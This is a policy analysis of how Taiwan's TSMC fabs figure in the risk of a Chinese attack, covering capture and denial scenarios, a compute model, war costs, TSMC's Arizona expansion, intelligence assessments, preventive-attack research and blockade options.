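*Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) focuses more on Washington's choice than on Beijing's. Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities argues that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify an American war with a nuclear-armed China. He worries that the company's investment of about $250 billion in American plants may work as "a large bribe" to defend Taiwan. This worry is in tension with the view that chips matter little. If chips could draw the United States into a war, Beijing has to allow for that, so the world's stake in Taiwan deters it to some extent.

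### The proposed Chinese bar on foreign fabs

Hsiao's most interesting evidence is a Chinese proposal to stop foreign chipmakers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and others. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that regulators had asked companies about such rules. The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports* says that Beijing had not yet decided. Hsiao argues that a government hoping to capture Taiwan's fabs would not be trying to separate its AI industry from them.

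In October the Commerce Ministry published a draft list of technologies whose export it wants to ban or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict technology for designing AI chips with several dies side by side or stacked. This restriction might let officials control which designs go to TSMC, but the article mentions no specific ban on using foreign fabs. A month later the American rules stopped most of these orders anyway.

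The proposal is decent evidence that Beijing isn't counting on seizing the fabs, but much weaker evidence about whether it plans to cut off Taiwan's chips. A government that planned to do so, or simply feared that a war would, would want its own companies to stop relying on those chips first. Beijing also has a reason unrelated to war, since Washington has been cutting off Chinese customers for years and any sensible government would look for other suppliers.

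### Where the three views part

The disagreements come down mostly to three questions:

| Question | Chips deter | Chips attract an attack | Chips matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could China capture the fabs in working order? | No, or Taiwan can make sure that it doesn't | It doesn't need to if it only wants denial | No |
| Would stopping Taiwan's production help China? | No, China would lose too much | Yes, the United States would lose more | Perhaps, but a war would cost far more |
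| Do Chinese leaders think a decisive AI breakthrough is near? | The argument doesn't depend on this | Perhaps not now, but they could come to | Probably not, and they wanted Taiwan anyway |

**Capture.** Sacks and Defense Priorities argue that China couldn't keep the fabs running without foreign machines, parts and materials. McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would probably find a way eventually, as they did when they used older machines to make 7 nm chips. He has a stake in this because he proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chipmaking machines if China invaded. The dispute is only about seizing the fabs, so someone could agree with Sacks and still worry about denial.

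**Denial.** The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, by Epoch AI's estimates, and would keep that compute if TSMC stopped work tomorrow. An attack would therefore slow the growth of American compute rather than remove the lead. Stopping new chips would probably come too late to prevent an AI breakthrough six months away, and if the breakthrough were fifteen years away, other countries would have time to replace Taiwan's fabs. Denial makes most sense if Chinese leaders expect a breakthrough in perhaps two to five years and are confident enough about the date to start a war over it.

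**Beliefs about a breakthrough.** Beijing's curbs on Nvidia's H200 are some evidence that China's leaders don't expect an AI breakthrough soon. If Beijing suddenly let in every chip it could get and gave most of them to one or two companies, that would suggest its leaders had changed their minds. They would then have more reason to fear American progress, but the extra chips would also give them a better chance of catching up without a war.

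Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think American rhetoric could help bring about such a change. Beijing has limited knowledge of what happens inside American AI companies, so it may judge partly by what officials and executives say in public. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced its rule on renting chips as a restriction on "American Super Intelligence Technology". Chinese officials may dismiss this wording as salesmanship, but they can't be sure it is.

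## What a war would do to each side's computing power, and what is known of Beijing's plans

If China captured Taiwan's fabs, it would find them very hard to run. Losing their chips would greatly slow American AI, but China would still need years to close the gap in compute. A war would also probably harm China's economy more than America's.

### Running captured fabs

TSMC's factories depend constantly on foreign suppliers. ASML's engineers maintain the lithography machines, Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and American companies supply spare parts, software and much of the other equipment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because the factories would stop working once they lost contact with these suppliers.

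An occupier would also need the fabs' staff. The most advanced machines might not work for even a day without someone managing them, according to Gaurav Yadav and Robert Reason's report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on what Taiwan could do with its fabs during an invasion. Much of what TSMC's engineers know comes from experience and isn't in any manual, and some of them would flee or refuse to work.

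Captured fabs could still become useful after a few years. Chinese engineers could start with the older production lines, since they already run similar DUV machines, and could take EUV machines apart to learn how to build their own. They might also find photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, for American chips. With the right masks and a working fab, they could print copies without the design files. But this would do very little to help China overtake the United States within two or three years.

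### Disabling or destroying them

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could switch off its EUV machines remotely. An attacker who first cut Taiwan's undersea cables might block the command, but staff inside a fab could do as much damage by hand.

Yadav and Reason compare four things Taiwan might do or rely on. The most drastic is McKinney and Peter Harris's proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy its fabs. Yadav and Reason doubt that Beijing would believe the threat, or care enough about chips to call off an invasion. Carrying out the threat could also hurt Taiwan, because Chinese propaganda would blame the "separatists" for wrecking the economy and the United States would have one less reason to fight for the island.

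Yadav and Reason think quiet sabotage of important equipment would be more credible, though only as a last resort. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, seemed to have something similar in mind in 2022, when he said China might capture the "golden hen" but would get no golden eggs. Taiwan or its allies could also evacuate key engineers, but they would have to know in advance which people were irreplaceable and find room for them during a war. Other countries could also cut off supplies to the occupied fabs. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions at first but doubt that governments would keep them up, because they would be expensive for everyone.

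None of this would deter an attack meant only to deny the United States the fabs, because destroying them would achieve Beijing's aim.

### An illustrative model of denial

A rough model shows how much China could gain by cutting off the supply of Taiwanese chips. It assumes that a war stops all chip production in Taiwan at the end of 2026 but damages no data centres.

| Input | Assumption | Basis |
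|---|---|---|
| Chinese compute at the start | 4 million H100-equivalents | Twice the 2 million or so it had at the end of 2025 |
| American compute at the start | 28 million | Seven times China's, the ratio in Epoch AI's estimates |
| New American chips from Taiwan | None | About 17 million a year before the war |
| Chinese output in the first year | 1 million | Twice Huawei's expected 2026 output without foreign memory |

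The 17 million figure is 72% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, because 72% of the world's compute ends up in the United States. Including other suppliers would raise it. The American starting figure is probably somewhat low too, which makes the comparison more favourable to China.

The United States and its allies could replace some of the lost chips. TSMC expects its Arizona site to make tens of thousands of wafers a month. About 60 Blackwell dies fit on a wafer, enough for 30 chips, and each chip is worth roughly 2.5 H100s. If 10,000 wafers a month went to Blackwell chips, the result would be:

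10,000 × 12 × 30 × 2.5 = 9 million H100-equivalents a year

Packaging and memory would limit this, because most of the advanced packaging is in Taiwan and most of the memory comes from South Korea, which a war might also disrupt. Suppose that American companies could finish only a third of these chips, or 3 million H100-equivalents a year. The time China would need to match American compute is then:

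| Chinese output | If the United States adds nothing | If it adds 3 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 million a year | 24 years | Never |
| Grows by 50% a year | About 6 years | About 8 years |
| Doubles every year | Between 4 and 5 years | Just over 5 years |

The last row assumes conditions very favourable to China. Chinese output would have to reach 16 million H100-equivalents in the fifth year, near the top of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, during or just after a war. China's fabs rely mostly on foreign machines, and the suppliers would presumably stop sending spare parts. Smugglers and foreign data centres would also have no new chips to offer Chinese companies.

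The model leaves out chip failures. Including them would improve China's relative position, because more of its chips would be new. If one in twenty American chips failed each year, 28 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 22 million after five years. China might also hack or bomb American data centres, but then the United States would probably attack Chinese ones.

### How much denial would delay a breakthrough

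American AI would keep improving without new chips, because researchers would find better ways to use the old ones. An earlier calculation assumed that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from additional compute and threefold from better methods. Without new chips, only the threefold growth would be left:

log 12 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.3

So a year's normal progress would take about 2.3 years. The delay may be longer, since researchers need compute to discover better methods.

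The US government could shorten the delay by making companies share their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the leading developer had a fifth of American compute, giving it the rest would multiply its supply by five, which is more than training compute normally grows in a year. Other AI services would suffer, but a government that expected a decisive breakthrough might accept that, especially in wartime. An attack meant to slow the American project could therefore make it larger and more urgent.

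Beijing might get much of the same benefit through a trade deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. If Washington let those companies rent chips from American cloud providers, the American advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to three to five times by 2030. In the war model, it would fall to about 2.3 times by the end of 2030 if Chinese output grew by 50% a year and the United States added nothing. The war outcome is better for China, but not by enough to make a war look sensible when a deal is available.

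A deal may not stay available, because Washington could strictly enforce its export controls and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium Group expects that America's advantage in computing power would then reach twelvefold in 2027 and be between fivefold and seventeenfold by 2030, depending on how quickly China's own production grew. Beijing would be most tempted to cut off America's supply of Taiwanese chips in the seventeenfold case, where China's own chip industry had failed, but China would then also take longest to catch up after an attack.

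### The economic cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. This is more than either the Covid-19 pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis cost. Bloomberg's previous estimate, from January 2024, was about the same for the world, with first-year losses of 40% of output for Taiwan, 16.7% for China and 6.7% for the United States.

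Collins and Erickson (2024) warn in *Annexation of Taiwan* that a major interruption in the supply of Taiwan's chips could do as much economic damage as the Second World War, or more. Their comparison is looser than Bloomberg's model, and they want the United States to do much more to deter China. Nobody can check these estimates against experience, because no two countries that traded so much have fought a major war since chips became essential. But even if the true losses were half of Bloomberg's figures, a war would still cause a severe recession in China.

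The loss of chips alone would probably also hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others, and found China 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. Taiwan makes huge numbers of ordinary chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, as well as advanced AI chips. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* raises the possibility that Chinese leaders expect the United States to be hurt more. That would be reasonable if only AI companies mattered, because American ones buy most of Taiwan's advanced AI chips. But Chinese leaders would have to care much more about AI than about the rest of their economy for this to look worthwhile.

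### TSMC in Arizona

The argument that Beijing has to act soon relies on American companies becoming less dependent on Taiwan. They are, but slowly. This is how far TSMC had got in early December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and, for the equipment dates and the fourth fab, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*:

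| Factory | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Due to receive equipment from late 2026 and start volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Due to receive equipment from September 2027 and start volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 planned | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
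| Fifth fab | Not announced | TSMC broke ground on 4 December 2026, with no production date |
| First packaging plant | | Early construction |

The first Arizona fab can already make dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rubin, the next generation, needs TSMC's N3 process, so Arizona can't make it before the second fab is ready. TSMC completed the shell of that fab in 2025, but it then has to install the machines, get them to produce good chips reliably and let customers test their designs, which takes about two years.

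Packaging is the more serious weakness. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported that the first Arizona chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD had gone to Taiwan for advanced packaging. If a war started now, the Arizona fabs could keep making dies, but American companies would struggle to turn most of them into finished AI chips. A packaging plant would therefore do more for American security in the next few years than another fab.

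Official targets are much more ambitious than these dates suggest. At the ceremony for the fifth fab, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that when President Trump took office, the United States made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used, and that the share was heading for 40% and then 50%, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in January 2029. Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the factories will matter much before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

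TSMC's own figures also make Trump's target look out of reach. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* puts Arizona's share of the company's capacity for 2 nm and better processes at around 30% once the announced fabs are complete. Nearly all the rest would be in Taiwan, and the third Arizona fab may not start volume production until the end of the decade.

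Trump also told the crowd that TSMC was investing $365 billion. The company corrected this to $265 billion, which includes the extra $100 billion it promised in July. According to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the money followed from a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan and will pay for 12 chip and packaging plants.

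A war with China would cause some trouble even for a complete chip supply chain in Arizona. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths they need.

China's opportunity to cut the United States off from Taiwan's chips is therefore shrinking, but it will probably last into the early 2030s. By then, China may need it less.

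### What 2027 means

In a December 2025 report, the Pentagon said China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. But three months later, the American intelligence agencies judged in their joint public report, ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, that Beijing had no current plan to invade in 2027 and had set no date for unification, according to Reuters. The agencies think China would rather achieve unification without force.

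Both statements can be true, because the Pentagon was describing a capability that the PLA is trying to build, and the intelligence agencies were describing what Chinese leaders intend to do. Armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments never start. Intentions are also harder to track than a military buildup, which takes years and is in large part visible in satellite images, because leaders can change their minds in a week and only a few people in Beijing may know.

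The 2027 date became famous after William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns also said that an order to be ready was not a decision to invade, but many people took it to mean that Xi planned to invade that year. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that the 2026 assessment contradicts that interpretation.

China may not have the capability by 2027, either. The assessment describes the PLA's progress as "steady but uneven" and reports that Chinese officials know a landing would be extremely difficult and could easily fail. A landing would be much harder if American forces intervened, which is why the PLA has invested heavily in keeping them away. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) points to the DF-27, a missile that can attack ships and has a range of 5,000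 to 8,000 kilometres.

The intelligence agencies' judgement is the best public evidence about Beijing's plans, because the agencies can draw on intercepted messages and informants as well as published documents. But it covers what leaders planned in early 2026, so it is weak evidence about 2028 or 2030. Before a full invasion, China would have to gather ships, troops, fuel and medical supplies along its coast, which would probably give some warning, as Russia's preparations did before it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

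### Forecasts and events in late 2026

Collins and Erickson expected in 2024 that Beijing would probably try to annex Taiwan by the end of the decade unless the United States greatly strengthened its deterrence. By annexation they mean using force or the threat of it, which need not involve an invasion, so their forecast is closer to the intelligence assessment than it sounds.

Ningrong Liu thinks many observers overstate the danger, as he argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (2026). Liu grew up in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, when people there expected a war. The province is now building railways, industrial parks and an airport three kilometres from the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen. Liu argues that a government expecting war soon would spend its money on mobilisation and stronger defences instead. This is weak evidence of patience, because local officials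 like to build regardless of military plans, and an army can use railways and airports too.

Liu also points out that Taiwan was low on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Trump has treated a delayed $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as something to bargain with. This could make war less likely, if Beijing thinks it can get what it wants by negotiating, or more likely, if it concludes that the United States wouldn't fight.

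Taiwan's local elections on 28 November went against Beijing. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which rejects China's claim to the island, won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. The Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with China, won 11 and kept Taipei. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks the result makes the ruling party more likely to win the national elections in 2028. Chinese leaders who had hoped for a friendlier government that year may become more pessimistic about peaceful unification, for reasons unrelated to AI.

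Beijing says publicly that Taiwan is an internal matter and that the United States must stop selling arms to the island. In May 2026 Xi warned Trump that mishandling the issue could lead to conflict. Trump has said that Xi promised not to attack while he is president, but Beijing has never confirmed this.

### RAND's work on preventive attack

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much AI affects its thinking about Taiwan, so researchers have tried to work out under what conditions it would. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper discussed in the newsletter Import AI, found that the risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on leaders' beliefs about how powerful AI will become. People who want governments to take advanced AI seriously may therefore make one more likely if they succeed in both Washington and Beijing.

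A RAND paper published in June 2026, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), simulates this rivalry as a game in which the United States and China respond to each other's moves. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The method can show which beliefs would make an attack rational, but not whether Xi holds them.

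A simple example, separate from RAND's model, shows how such reasoning works. Suppose that Chinese leaders think an attack on Taiwan would have a 40% chance of success this year and 50% next year, because the PLA is improving. They also believe that an American AI breakthrough would make success impossible. Their chance of success if they wait a year depends on how likely they think that breakthrough is:

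10% likely: 0.9 × 50% = 45%, so waiting is better

30% likely: 0.7 × 50% = 35%, so attacking now is better

The two options are equal if the chance of a breakthrough is 20%. Leaders who thought it was lower would wait, and next year they would face the same choice again. They could also decide not to attack in either year, since even a 50% chance of success may be far too low for a war that could remove them from power.

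The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) divides the race to AGI into four phases. First both countries pursue AGI, then one is about to build it, then one has it, and finally both have it. The argument that Taiwan's chips make an attack more likely applies mainly to the second phase. But CNAS warns that AGI may arrive gradually, or without anyone outside the project being able to tell. Beijing might then never know that the race had reached the second phase, or might wrongly believe that it had.

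*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making AI development resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a preventive attack would be less useful. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower made its nuclear forces harder to destroy so that the other had less to gain by striking first. For chips, this might mean packaging plants outside Taiwan and large stocks of memory and spare parts. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with restraint and reassurance on both sides. But the United States needs years to build this resilience, and Beijing could see the work as a reason to act before it is finished.

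### Blockade and coercion

China could also put pressure on Taiwan without invading. It could have its coast guard stop and inspect ships, which analysts call a quarantine, or use its navy and air force to close the island's ports. Voronoi, a data graphics site, reports that the PLA's December 2025 exercise surrounded Taiwan more tightly than earlier ones and simulated blockades of important ports. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, most American and Taiwanese specialists thought China could carry out a blockade, but only about a quarter of the Americans and a sixth of the Taiwanese thought it could carry out an invasion.

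A blockade would stop the fabs fairly quickly. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. It gets about half of its electricity from gas and usually has less than two weeks' supply of gas in storage. Chips leave the island mostly by air, so closing the ports wouldn't stop exports at once, but without power and imported chemicals there would soon be no chips to export. Bloomberg's 2024 study estimated that a blockade would cost China 8.9% of its output in the first year, about half as much as a war. China could also call off a blockade, but it couldn't undo the destruction of the fabs.

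A short blockade wouldn't slow American AI much. An advanced chip takes three months or more to make, so American companies might lose about six months of new supply from a three-month stoppage. They would then speed up their move out of Taiwan. A blockade that lasted for years would slow American AI as much as the war in the model above, but the United States and its allies would have plenty of time to try to break it.

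China might get more out of coercion if it wanted access to the chips. It could offer to let ships through if TSMC resumed work for Huawei, for example, or seize a small island such as Kinmen and threaten to go further. Yadav and Reason cite two military writers, Piers Wood and Charles Ferguson, who thought taking the outer islands first might weaken the American case for intervening, since it wouldn't look like a full attack on Taiwan.

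Collins and Erickson consider a case in which China gains political control of Taiwan with little fighting and takes over TSMC intact. They call it "Silicon Škoda Works", after the Czech arms manufacturer that Germany took over in 1939 without a battle. China would have working fabs and probably most of their staff, which it could hardly get by invading. But unlike Škoda, which could go on making guns without foreign help, TSMC would still need machines, parts and chemicals from companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If those countries' governments cut off supplies together, they could stop the fabs within months. If they needed TSMC's output too badly to do that, China would have a share of the world's best chips and a say in who else received any.
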